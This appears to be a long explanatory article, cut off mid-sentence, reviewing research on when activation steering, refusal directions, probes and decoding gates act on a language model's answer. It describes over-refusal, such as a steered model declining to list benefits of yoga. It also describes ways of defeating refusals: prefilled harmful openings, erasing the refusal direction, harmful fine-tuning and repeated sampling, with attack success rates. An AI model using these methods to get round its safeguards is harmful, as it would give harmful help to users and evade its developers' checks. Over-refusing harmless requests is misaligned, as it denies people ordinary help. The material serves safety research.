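# Whether safety interventions must act on every generated token or only the first

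## How a response is generated and where a safeguard can act

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and some add safeguards that work while the model runs, such as software that alters the model's internal computation to make a refusal more likely, or a classifier that inspects the answer and can stop it. These safeguards may act once at the opening, at every token, or only at tokens chosen by some rule. Researchers disagree about how much of this is necessary. A safeguard that acts only at the opening takes little computation and interferes little with the model, but it works only if a safe opening keeps the rest of the answer safe. Acting throughout can catch an answer that turns harmful later, but it takes more computation, lowers the quality of the writing or leads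 the model to refuse more harmless requests.

### From prompt to answer

To produce each token, the model reads all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a prompt x, the probability of a complete answer y is therefore a product with one factor per token:

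P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Every factor after the first depends on tokens that the model has itself written, and ordinary generation has no step for deleting one.

A chat model receives the user's words inside a chat template, which surrounds them with fixed marker tokens. One marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a short assistant header signals that the model's answer comes next. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, call everything in the template after the user's instruction the "post-instruction tokens". They focus their analysis on these tokens because at those positions the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer.

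Each token passes through the model's stack of layers. At every layer, the token has a hidden state, a list of numbers (4,096 in a typical model with eight billion parameters), and the layer adds the outputs of two components to this list. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second, a feed-forward network, then transforms the result for that token alone. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

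Attention matters most for the question of timing. At each layer, the model computes a key and a value from the hidden state of every token, and a query from the hidden state of the current one. It gives each position j the weight exp(query · key_j / √d), where d is the length of a key, and takes the weighted average of the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the answer grows, so the software stores and reuses them. If someone alters the hidden state at a single position, the software also stores the keys and values computed from the altered state, and every later token attends to them without further intervention. The altered state may also change the word that the model writes, which then becomes part of the model's input. Zhu and Zhu (2026), who alter only the first few hidden states in *One Token Can Be Enough*, describe both routes and acknowledge that their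 behavioural experiments do not distinguish between them.

### Which position is the first token

The hidden state at the last token of the prompt produces the first token of the answer, and "first token" may refer to either position in papers. Zhu and Zhu's single-token intervention changes the hidden state at the final prompt token. Their five-token version covers that position and the first four generated tokens. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, give prompt tokens negative positions and the first generated token position zero, which is one place later than where Zhu and Zhu begin.

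A change at the final prompt token can alter the first word of the response, for example from "Sure" to "Sorry". A change one position later, to the hidden state of the first generated token, can affect only the second word onwards. Strictly defined, a first-token intervention is therefore a single change at the position that determines the first generated token, with nothing changed afterwards. Zhu and Zhu's single-token method fits this definition.

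### Steering and the gate

Activation steering is the most common way of changing a model's computation while it runs. It adds a chosen vector to the hidden states at one or more layers. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, write the operation in a form that makes the schedule explicit:

new h_t = h_t + m_t·α·v

Here h_t is the hidden state at step t in a chosen layer, v is a direction of length one, and α is the strength, which can be negative to push the model away from a behaviour. The gate m_t is 1 if the intervention applies at step t and 0 otherwise. If step 1 processes the final prompt token and produces the first answer token, the competing schedules differ only in the values of m_t.

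| Schedule | Gate | Steps changed in a 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| First token only | m_t = 1 when t = 1, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| First k tokens | m_t = 1 when t ≤ k, otherwise 0 | 5, if k = 5 |
| Every token | m_t = 1 for every t | 300 |
| Selected tokens | m_t = 1 when a score s_t ≤ τ, otherwise 0 | about 30, if τ admits a tenth of them |

In the last row, s_t measures how closely the current hidden state already matches the wanted behaviour, and τ is a threshold. Eshraghi and colleagues compute s_t as the dot product of h_t and v, reversing the sign when the aim is to suppress a behaviour, so a low score marks a token that needs intervention. Other gates choose tokens at random with a fixed probability or keep a running record of how far recent tokens have strayed.

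Writing the gate separately from α separates which tokens to steer from how hard to steer them. Eshraghi and colleagues hold the strength fixed, give every selective method the same budget (the expected fraction of steered tokens) and vary only the choice of tokens. Comparisons between short and long interventions seldom isolate that choice. When Zhu and Zhu compare spans of different lengths, they retune the strength for each one, trying values from 0.01 to 10, because a stronger intervention can partly make up for a shorter one. Any finding that one token suffices therefore applies to a particular strength.

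### The refusal direction

The vector v has to come from somewhere, and the usual recipe is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the hidden states at the same layer and position, averages each set and subtracts:

r = (mean hidden state on harmful requests) − (mean hidden state on harmless requests)

Dividing r by its length gives v. Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 requests of each kind, at every layer and every post-instruction position, which gave them many candidate vectors for each model. They then used a separate validation set to choose the candidate that worked best for switching refusal both off and on.

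In each of 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, a single direction controlled refusal. Adding r to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, for example, one model declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction made the models answer harmful requests. Erasing replaces h with h − (v·h)v, which is the steering formula with the strength set to cancel the hidden state's component along v.

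Arditi and colleagues extracted the vector from one position near the end of the prompt. They added it at every token position in the prompt and answer, but in only one layer, and they erased it at every position in every layer. Their experiments establish that the vector controls refusal when the intervention is applied at every position. They did not test it at one position alone, so the work does not show whether intervening at every position is necessary.

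The best position for extracting the direction also varies by model. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an earlier post on the same work, reports that the last prompt token works well for most models, but that another position at the end of the instruction works better for some. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth from last in Llama-3.1-8B.

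Later research has found more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals based on the model lacking an ability. Steering along any of them still produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two further results. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness, extracted at the instruction, from a direction for refusal, extracted just after it. They showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful when an attack has suppressed its refusal. If that is right, the best place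 to detect harm may differ from the best place to cause a refusal.

### Writing and reading

Steering changes the model's computation by writing to its hidden states, while a monitor only reads them. The simplest monitor is a linear probe, which multiplies each value in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained linear probes at 20 positions along the prompt to predict whether a model would eventually refuse. The probes' predictions were weak over most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end.

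Writing disturbs the model at every position it touches, on harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and the disturbance can accumulate over a long answer. Reading leaves the answer unchanged unless the monitor raises an alarm, but it requires computation, adds delay and produces false alarms. A developer may therefore have good reason to write once and read throughout, and evidence about how often to write does not settle how often to read. For example, an experiment in which writing once at the opening produces lasting refusals does not show that reading only the opening would reveal an answer that turns harmful 400 tokens later.

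Some methods both score tokens and steer them. The selective gate of Eshraghi and colleagues must score every token to decide which few to steer, so only its steering is sparse.

A monitor that reads hidden states can also vary the position it reads, an option absent from the plain steering formula. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a method that inserts the assistant header partway through an answer and reads the hidden state there. Hidden states at the inserted header cleanly separated harmful from harmless answers, and more so as the answer grew longer, while those at the last generated token left the two mixed together. A monitor that fails when reading the last generated token may therefore succeed when reading a header inserted at the same point in the answer.

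### How researchers measure success

Four measures recur in this literature. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model refuses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer in a given test, which usually includes some attempt to defeat the safeguard. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. Yang and colleagues, for example, measure it on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that a model is likely to refuse by mistake. Capability is how well the model still performs other tasks, and researchers commonly measure it as accuracy on tests such as MMLU-Pro, which spans many academic subjects, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

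None of these measures means much alone. A model that refuses every request has a perfect attack success rate of zero but is useless. Ri and colleagues therefore describe attack success and over-refusal as in tension and look for methods that lower both.

The figures also depend on how answers are judged. Arditi and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". They concede that this method cannot detect whether the rest of the answer is harmful, so they add a second score from a classifier, Llama Guard 2. Ri and colleagues take a vote among four classifiers. Test conditions can matter even more than the choice of judge. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from one version of Llama-2 7B, the attack success rate was 22.6 per cent with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation)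 and 79.9 per cent without it. Comparisons within a study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

Two testing practices favour interventions that act at the opening of an answer. One is cutting answers short, which prevents the test from detecting harm that would have appeared later. Arditi and colleagues, for example, stopped every answer at 512 tokens, a common limit. The other is phrase-matching, which records a success as soon as it finds an apology.

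### Where the dispute began

The present argument goes back to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). They compared chat models with their base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety training. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. The chat models' refusals usually opened with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of cases, and the chat version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7 per cent.

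Qi and colleagues then gave the base models such an opening as a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the answer that the model continues as its own. The percentages below are the share of answers that were harmful.

| Base model | No prefill | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4 | 14.1 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

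With the longest of these openings, the Gemma model without safety training gave harmful answers less often than the safety-trained version did with no prefill (2.1 per cent). Qi and colleagues explain this by ordinary language, in which a text that starts to refuse generally goes on refusing. The bare apology prevented harmful answers least well, presumably because a person can apologise and then answer anyway. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe merely by changing its first few words.

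To test whether training works this way, Qi and colleagues measured how much the chat model and the base model disagree at each position of a harmful answer. Another model, with its safeguards removed, had written harmful answers to all 330 instructions. At position k, they gave both models the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions for the next token, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and increases as they differ more. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. They called this shallow safety alignment and attributed it to training that rarely shows a model a refusal after a harmful start.

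The product formula shows why this is a weakness. The probability of a harmful answer h is P(h₁ | x), the probability of its first token, multiplied by the probability of the remaining tokens given that first one. Training can make the whole product zero by driving the first factor to zero, even if the second stays at 1. The model then never starts the harmful answer on its own, but always completes it if something else supplies the first token. Real models show a less extreme version of this pattern. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1 per cent of cases. The rate rose to 51.5 per cent with ten tokens and 57.0 per cent with forty, so most of the effect came from the first five.

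Their remedy was further training on what they call safety recovery examples. Each consists of a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer, and then, abruptly, a refusal. The text is not natural, and that is the point: human writers would not think to produce it, so ordinary training data lacks it. In half the examples k was zero, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. Only 256 such triplets went into the training set, alongside harmless requests paired with the model's own original answers, which served to keep its other behaviour in place. With λ as the weight on safety, the training minimised

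λ × (average of −log P(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)) + (1 − λ) × (average of −log P(original answer | harmless request))

with λ set to 0.2. The attack success rate after five harmful tokens fell from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent, and after forty from 57.0 to 4.5. General usefulness hardly suffered: judged against a reference model's answers, the retrained model won 49.5 per cent of comparisons, down from 51.8. The gain was smaller against prompts that an optimisation program had tuned to defeat the safeguard, where the rate on HEx-PHI fell from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent. Forty tokens is also not very deep, in answers that commonly run to several hundred.

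This remedy does not fit either side of the later dispute exactly. It changes the model's weights, so it has no gate and adds no computation when the model runs, but it aims to make refusal available at any depth. Another experiment by Qi and colleagues supports protecting the opening tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples destroys a chat model's refusals, and it changes the predictions for the first few tokens most. The researchers added a penalty that held the first five tokens close to the original model and left the later ones nearly free. With the penalty, the attack success rate after such fine-tuning was 4.6 per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat, against 88.9 per cent without it. Protecting five positions was almost enough against that threat, but it could not be enough against a prefill, which bypasses those positions.

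People who would intervene only at the start can cite the paper's finding that base models became nearly safe with a few words of refusal, while those who would intervene throughout can cite its finding that chat models became unsafe without those words. Llama-2 and the first Gemma are old models, but safety can still depend on the opening words. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, written for the research organisation FAR.AI, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that this leading open-weight model complied with only 0.3 per cent of direct harmful requests, but that its refusals still depended heavily on how its answer opened.

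## The case for intervening only at the start

If refusals depend on how an answer opens, a developer could try to strengthen them by controlling only the opening. Supporters hold that the first few tokens set the course of an answer, so one early change can have most of the effect of a change repeated at every token. It should also disturb the model less, because it doesn't act directly on the later tokens, which hold most of the useful content. Zhu and Zhu suggest that steering may act more like a push that redirects the answer than a control signal that must stay on.

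Much of the appeal of intervening only at the start comes from a comparison with prompting. An instruction to be polite enters the model once, before the answer begins, and still affects the last sentence. Steering usually acts at every token, yet Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* that existing steering methods consistently underperformed prompting, even on simple instructions. One possible explanation is that steering goes on for too long.

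Several groups have built methods on this idea. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train steering vectors for use on only a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt. A post on the same work, *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, explains that the intervention should be "just enough for concept incorporation" but not so much that it corrupts the model's knowledge and reasoning. Because the number of altered tokens doesn't grow with the length of the answer, the overhead was 37 times lower than that of steering the whole sequence. This figure covers only the steering, which takes far less computation than running the model's layers. Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*, train a single artificial token, made up of about 4,096 numbers, which is added to the front of the input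 to reduce over-refusal.

### Prefix Steering

Zhu and Zhu's experiments, published in October 2026, test the claim most directly. Their method, Prefix Steering, applies an ordinary steering vector for a fixed number of positions, starting at the final prompt token. They compared one-token and five-token versions with full steering, prompting and the unmodified model, using two sizes each of Qwen3 (1.7 and 14 billion parameters) and OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion). They steered either by adding the vector to the hidden state or by using COAST, which rotates the hidden state to a chosen angle from the vector without changing the state's length.

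| Task | Wanted behaviour | Test material | Capability measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | No harmful assistance | HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests | MMLU-Pro |
| Sentiment | Clearly positive reply | Negative film-review sentences | MMLU-Pro |
| Politeness | Courteous reply | Impolite messages | MMLU-Pro |
| Boxed answer | Final answer inside a box | MATH-500 | MATH-500 accuracy |
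| Plain answer | Final answer in plain text | MATH-500 | MATH-500 accuracy |

Each vector is a difference in means, taken at the final prompt token. This is probably a good place to measure, because *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares several sources for steering vectors and finds the last token before generation the strongest. But this choice may also favour one-token steering, which applies the vector where Zhu and Zhu measured it, whereas full steering applies it to hundreds of generated tokens whose hidden states had no part in the measurement.

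For each duration, they tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of a hidden state at the chosen layer. At the highest strength, the added vector dominates the hidden state. For COAST, they tried five angles from 10 to 90 degrees. Using 50 tuning examples, they picked the setting with the best control among those that kept at least 80 per cent of the unsteered capability score. A model that scores 50 per cent unsteered could therefore fall to 40. This threshold prevents a method from ranking first by severely damaging the model's capabilities, but the grid is coarse. Because neighbouring strengths differ tenfold, one may have been too weak for full steering and the next too strong to meet the threshold. A finer grid might narrow full steering's disadvantage.

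In OLMo 3 7B, steering only a short prefix kept most of the safety gain from full steering and left MMLU-Pro accuracy higher. Extending the prefix increased control modestly but reduced capability further. Increasing the strength of full steering added little safety and greatly reduced accuracy. Across the four models and five tasks, one-token and five-token prefixes often but not always showed the same advantage. Full steering gave stronger control in some settings, so a developer who wants the highest possible refusal rate and will accept a less capable model may still prefer it.

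Steering had mixed results compared with prompting. Prompts did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering did better on safety and plain answers. The safety prompt was two short sentences telling the model to respond safely and refuse harmful requests, so the comparison does not cover the long, carefully tested system prompts that companies use.

One compromise is to fade the intervention out. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model* (2025) proposes a strength that starts high and decays, to avoid the problems that constant steering causes in multi-step reasoning. Zhu and Zhu tested linear and exponential fading in OLMo 3 7B, along with two methods that set the strength separately at each token. Some of these gave stronger control than intervening on a short prefix, but none consistently improved both control and capability.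 In the same comparison, intervening on the first five tokens generally gave stronger control but preserved less capability than intervening on only the first.

### An effect that outlasts the intervention

A refusal is weak evidence of lasting influence, because a model that has written "Sorry" will usually go on refusing anyway. The two formatting tasks are stronger evidence, because the model works through a mathematics problem, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, before writing the line being tested. Another language model judged the answers and accepted only those that ended with a line in the requested form.

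To make the vector, Zhu and Zhu took the average hidden state for 50 problems with the formatting instruction and subtracted the average for the same problems without it. They tested it on 400 other problems. Changing only the first one or five positions could still determine the form of the final line. This worked even for plain answers, which go against the models' apparent habit of boxing mathematical results.

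An early change can therefore affect text written much later. But formatting is an easier case than safety. A harmful request stays in the context throughout the answer, and an attacker can add text that encourages compliance, whereas nothing in a mathematics problem prompts the model to box its answer.

### What the safety test measured

Zhu and Zhu stopped each safety response at 512 tokens, the limit that Arditi and colleagues had used. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, then judged each response alongside the request. It was instructed to label a response safe if the response was a refusal or a benign reply without substantive harmful help. Unintelligible text did not count as safe, nor did a disclaimer followed by harmful instructions. This method is much better than searching for an apology, and it would catch a response that turned harmful within the limit, but it would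 miss one that turned harmful later.

The models also used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the test excludes cases where a deployed model may happen to sample a less probable, unsafe token. The requests did not include a prefill, which would have supplied the opening that the intervention is meant to control. Zhu and Zhu did not measure over-refusal, although their method steers every request, harmful or not. MMLU-Pro is a poor substitute for that measurement because its exam questions seldom resemble the requests that models refuse by mistake.

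Zhu and Zhu compute their safety vector by subtracting the average for harmful examples from the average for benign ones, the reverse of the order Arditi and colleagues used for the refusal direction. Judging by Arditi and colleagues' results, adding such a vector should weaken refusals. Yet in Zhu and Zhu's sample answer, one-token steering makes the model open with "Sorry" and refuse to explain a drug synthesis. Zhu and Zhu do not discuss this discrepancy. Perhaps their harmful and benign data sets differ in more than the harmfulness of the requests. The judge counts both refusals and harmless replies as safe, so the safety score alone does not show which the vector mostly produced.

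Zhu and Zhu call for tests on longer answers and on tasks that need control at several stages, and they say their experiments do not show that a steered model is safe to deploy.

### How one altered token can stand in for a prompt

Their theory explains why so brief a change might work at all. It concerns a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. With a_j as the weight of token j and v_j as its value, the head's output is:

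output = (sum of a_j·v_j) / (sum of a_j)

Suppose that someone adds one prompt token, p, after the last token of the request, n. Together the two tokens contribute a_n + a_p to the bottom of the fraction and a_n·v_n + a_p·v_p to the top. To get the same output without p, it is enough to alter token n until it contributes both amounts alone:

new weight = a_n + a_p

new value = (a_n·v_n + a_p·v_p) / (a_n + a_p)

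For example, if token n has weight 3 and value 2, the prompt token has weight 1 and value 10, and all other tokens have a total weight of 4 and an average value of 1, the output is (6 + 10 + 4) / 8 = 2.5. Without the prompt token, the output is 10/7, or about 1.4. Changing token n's weight and value to 4 brings the output back to (16 + 4) / 8 = 2.5, still without the prompt token.

The difficulty is that steering cannot set the weight and the value independently. Both depend on the same hidden state, so a vector r added to that state changes both. Zhu and Zhu solve this by building r from two parts:

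r = [a_p / (a_n + a_p)]·(h_p − h_n) + c·z

Here h_p and h_n are the hidden states of the two tokens. The part containing h_p − h_n produces the right value but usually the wrong weight. Adding the vector z corrects the weight, because z changes how strongly the query matches the key without changing the value. A suitable choice of the number c gives the required weight. The theorem assumes that such a z exists, which is a weak assumption. If a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and a head's value has 128, at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged.

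This r fits one query, but every later token has a different one. The match still holds exactly if the new query changes neither the weight of p relative to n nor the factor by which steering multiplies the weight of n. Each of these ratios depends on the query along only one direction. If queries have 128 numbers, they can therefore change in at least 126 independent directions without breaking the match. In the remaining directions, the error grows at most in proportion to how far the query moves. A single stored change can therefore keep imitating a prompt token for many later tokens.

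Steering more positions does not necessarily make the imitation more robust. With m prompt tokens and k steered positions, the number of free directions can fall as low as 128 − k − m, because each additional token can introduce another ratio that must stay fixed. Zhu and Zhu tested this on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, using the model's real attention calculation, including the normalisation and position encoding that the proof omits. The error grew as queries moved away from the matching set, and it was generally larger with more tokens.

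The proof also assumes that the other tokens' hidden states, the words of the continuation and the query at which the two outputs are compared are the same in both cases. In a working model, a change at one layer alters the queries, keys and values at the layers above, and a changed first word alters everything after it. All the heads in a layer also receive the same altered hidden state, so a single r must work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu construct a two-head case in which each head has a solution but no single r works for both.

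The theoretical r depends on the request, whereas Prefix Steering uses one averaged vector for every request. The main text describes the two kinds of vector as "highly correlated", but the appendix describes only "partial directional alignment". The theorem shows that one altered token can have the same effect as a prompt token within an attention head, but it does not show that this mechanism caused the steered models to refuse.

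### Trading duration for strength

The same fixed-state approach gives a rule for replacing a long, weak intervention with a single strong one. Adding λr at many positions shifts the head's output by λ, times the share of attention on those positions, times the change that r makes to a value. Adding βr at one position shifts it by β, times that position's share, times the same change. Setting the two shifts equal gives the matching strength:

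β* = λ × (attention on all steered positions) / (attention on the chosen position)

If λ = 0.1 and the chosen position receives a twentieth of the attention on the steered positions, β* is 0.1 × 20 = 2. If 128 steered positions received equal attention, β* would be 0.1 × 128 = 12.8.

The match would be exact if steering changed only the values, but it also changes the keys and therefore the attention weights. This introduces an error that depends on how strongly the query responds to the change. Zhu and Zhu compared full steering over 128 positions at λ = 0.1 with one-token steering at a range of strengths. The predicted strength, β*, gave the smallest average difference in attention output.

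The rule also suggests that a one-token change may be too weak for long answers. Full steering alters another position with every token, while the strength of a one-token change is fixed at the start. If all steered positions received equal attention, a one-token change of strength 2 would match full steering at strength 0.1 after 20 tokens, but would have only a tenth of the strength needed after 200. This is only a rough guide, because real attention is uneven and the rule leaves out full steering's direct effect on the token being written. Zhu and Zhu add that β* need not be the best strength for controlling behaviour, since a perfect imitation of full steering might reproduce its damage too.

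### What carries the effect forward

Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the effect persists through the stored keys and values or through the words already written, and there is evidence from related methods to support each explanation.

Bao and colleagues report that their prompt-only vectors work mainly by altering the stored keys and values. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a more direct method, which changes the stored keys and values once, without modifying the hidden states during generation. The method is meant to make models reason step by step.

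*VERS* (2026) reports the opposite for a method that edits the hidden states of reasoning models at paragraph breaks. In 789 answers totalling 1.93 million tokens, about 1 per cent of the tokens came immediately after an edited break, and the edit changed their probabilities by a median factor of 793. The edits could affect the other tokens only through the stored states, and those tokens' probabilities changed very little. The results may differ because Bao and colleagues trained their vectors specifically to work from the prompt.

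A further experiment casts doubt on the idea that a brief intervention puts the model into a lasting internal state. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers between had computed from it. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the effect unless it came late in the network, at around block 18 or beyond. The model had therefore not quickly converted the vector into a self-sustaining state. The experiment tracked the vector across layers, not from one token to the next, so it bears only indirectly on how long steering lasts.

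The difference between the two routes matters for safety. If the words of a refusal carry the effect, it lasts only while the text still reads like a refusal, so a later change of direction could undo it. An effect held in the stored keys and values would remain available to later tokens after such a change, though it may be too weak to keep the model refusing.

### Why an early change works better than a late one

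If the opening of a response largely determines the rest, an intervention should have less effect the later it is applied. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this on reasoning rather than safety in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They told models to answer mathematics problems without explanation, then steered them at a single step to make them reason anyway. They identified the features to steer with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a hidden state as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They also tried steering with a difference-in-means vector at the same step.

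The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Model | Direct answer | One step, mean-difference vector | One step, selected features | Prompt to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 68.4 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 34.6 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 | 16.2 | 74.0 | 78.1 |

Steering at one step recovered most of the benefit of a reasoning prompt. In the Llama model, steering a single feature was enough, and it worked by changing how the response began. For example, the most probable first tokens without steering were symbols and numbers such as "$" and "16", while the most probable with steering was "Let". But the choice of vector mattered greatly. The mean-difference vector, the type Zhu and Zhu use, did almost nothing in Qwen3-4B and little in Gemma. When one-token steering fails, the cause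 may therefore be a poor vector rather than too short an intervention.

He and colleagues then moved the steered step later in the Llama model's answers. With one feature, the benefit dropped sharply after the first step and soon almost disappeared. With ten features, it declined more gradually. Both results fit the view that the opening is the best moment to act, but the answers were very short. Unsteered answers averaged 17 tokens, and some direct answers ended after about three, so a delayed intervention often had little left to change. A late intervention could change much more of a harmful answer that ran to several hundred tokens.

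Another of their experiments complicates the parallel with safety. They suppressed 25 features throughout the prompt and the answer to stop Qwen3-4B from reasoning well when asked to work step by step, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1 to 12.1 per cent. They report no test that suppressed the features at only one step. The evidence that a single change can start a behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can prevent one, and a safeguard may have to do either.

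### Protecting a refusal from unlucky sampling

A safeguard can also act on the choice of tokens without changing the hidden states. The relevant setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Higher temperatures make text more varied, but they also make improbable openings more likely. Suppose a model assigns 99 per cent probability to a word that begins a refusal and 1 per cent to a word that begins compliance. Setting the temperature to 2 in effect takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results, which raises the chance of compliance to about 9 per cent.

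*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the opening of an answer to choose between greedy decoding and sampling. The method starts a trial answer greedily and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings. As soon as the trial can no longer match any of them, the method discards it and samples a new answer at the chosen temperature. If the trial continues to match, the method completes it greedily and returns it.

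The tests covered seven models and 2,650 prompts. At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9 per cent of the refusals the models gave under greedy decoding, and the new method preserved 98.3 per cent. The improvement matters more when someone can ask repeatedly. With ten ordinary samples per prompt, 14.5 to 38.2 per cent of the refused prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent answer instead of a refusal. The new method reduced that range to 1.5 to 11.9 per cent. It added only 2.2 to 4.3 per cent to the typical response time for requests the model did not refuse, because most trials ended after a few tokens.

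A short trial is enough because refusals tend to begin the same way. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful prompts from one benchmark, and 87 of those refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". On refused prompts, 43 per cent of samples at a temperature of 2 diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal. The trial misses some refusals, but only 4.3 per cent of the misses began by complying and refused later. Most of the others used unfamiliar wording or deflected the request.

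Howard and colleagues show that the opening of an answer is a good guide to whether a model will refuse, at least in answers capped at 128 tokens. They do not show that a safe opening is enough to keep a high-temperature answer safe, because once the software detects a refusal, it generates the whole answer greedily. Testing that claim would require fixing only the first few words and sampling the rest at high temperature. The method also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless requests, and it adds no protection when the model's greedy answer to a harmful request already complies.

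## The case for intervening throughout the response

A safeguard that acts only on the opening of a response cannot help once the response is already harmful. This can happen when an attacker supplies the opening as a prefill, or when a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat safety training) gets past the safeguard. Each later token then depends on harmful text, and Qi and colleagues found that chat models tend to continue such text. People who favour intervening throughout conclude that protection must be available at every point in the response.

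### How refusals fall with depth

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested this at far greater depths than the forty tokens Qi and colleagues had tried. They needed long harmful answers, which safety-trained models rarely write, so they fine-tuned a GPT model until it complied with every request in four standard sets. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. To test another model at depth d, they gave it a request and prefilled its response with the first d tokens of the matching harmful answer. They let it write 50 more tokens and counted the result as a refusal if those tokens contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot".

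On AdvBench, a set of openly harmful instructions, models that had refused nearly every request at the start of the response refused fewer than 10 per cent after 25 tokens of harmful text. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, fell more slowly but was below 25 per cent at 100 tokens. At 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused 0.4 per cent of the time.

Recovery training, the remedy that Qi and colleagues proposed, helped considerably. Gemma 2 9B with this training refused 58.1 per cent of the time at 500 tokens, although the training examples had contained at most 100 tokens of harmful text. The benefit still shrank with depth, and after 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions, the model's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90 to 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe an arms race in which an attacker need only supply more text than the training covered.

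Newer training methods have had mixed results. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method cut the average attack success rate from 49.6 to 21.7 per cent across five models and prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, but one of the five, Llama 3 8B, still gave harmful answers more than 83 per cent of the time. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 44.5 per cent for its own method on Qwen3-8B, against 69.3 to 73.4 per cent for the alternatives. Choosing training examples at random depths may be part of the problem. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) instead proposes searching the whole answer for the state from which the current model most strongly favours a harmful continuation, then training the model to recover from there.

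### Why a second header brings refusals back

Any-Depth Alignment, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, does not change the model's weights. It relies on the assistant header, which normally appears only once, just before the answer. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse immediately after this header. If the software inserts the header again partway through a harmful answer, many models refuse, because they are back at the position where their training to refuse is strongest. They can also attend to everything written so far, which gives them more evidence of harm than they had at the start.

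The method therefore uses shallow safety alignment. It gives the model a new opening wherever in the response the check takes place, rather than teaching it to refuse in mid-sentence.

To look for a mechanism, Zhang and colleagues tracked a few internal features associated with refusal in Gemma 2. The features were almost inactive throughout a harmful continuation and became active at the inserted header. This is only an illustration, because it was a single example and the tool they used to find the features was built for the version of Gemma without chat training. A comparison of different inserted tokens is more informative. The token that names the speaker generally gave the clearest signal, other header tokens also worked well, and a plain line break worked much less well.

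There are two versions of the method. The rethinking version works as follows:

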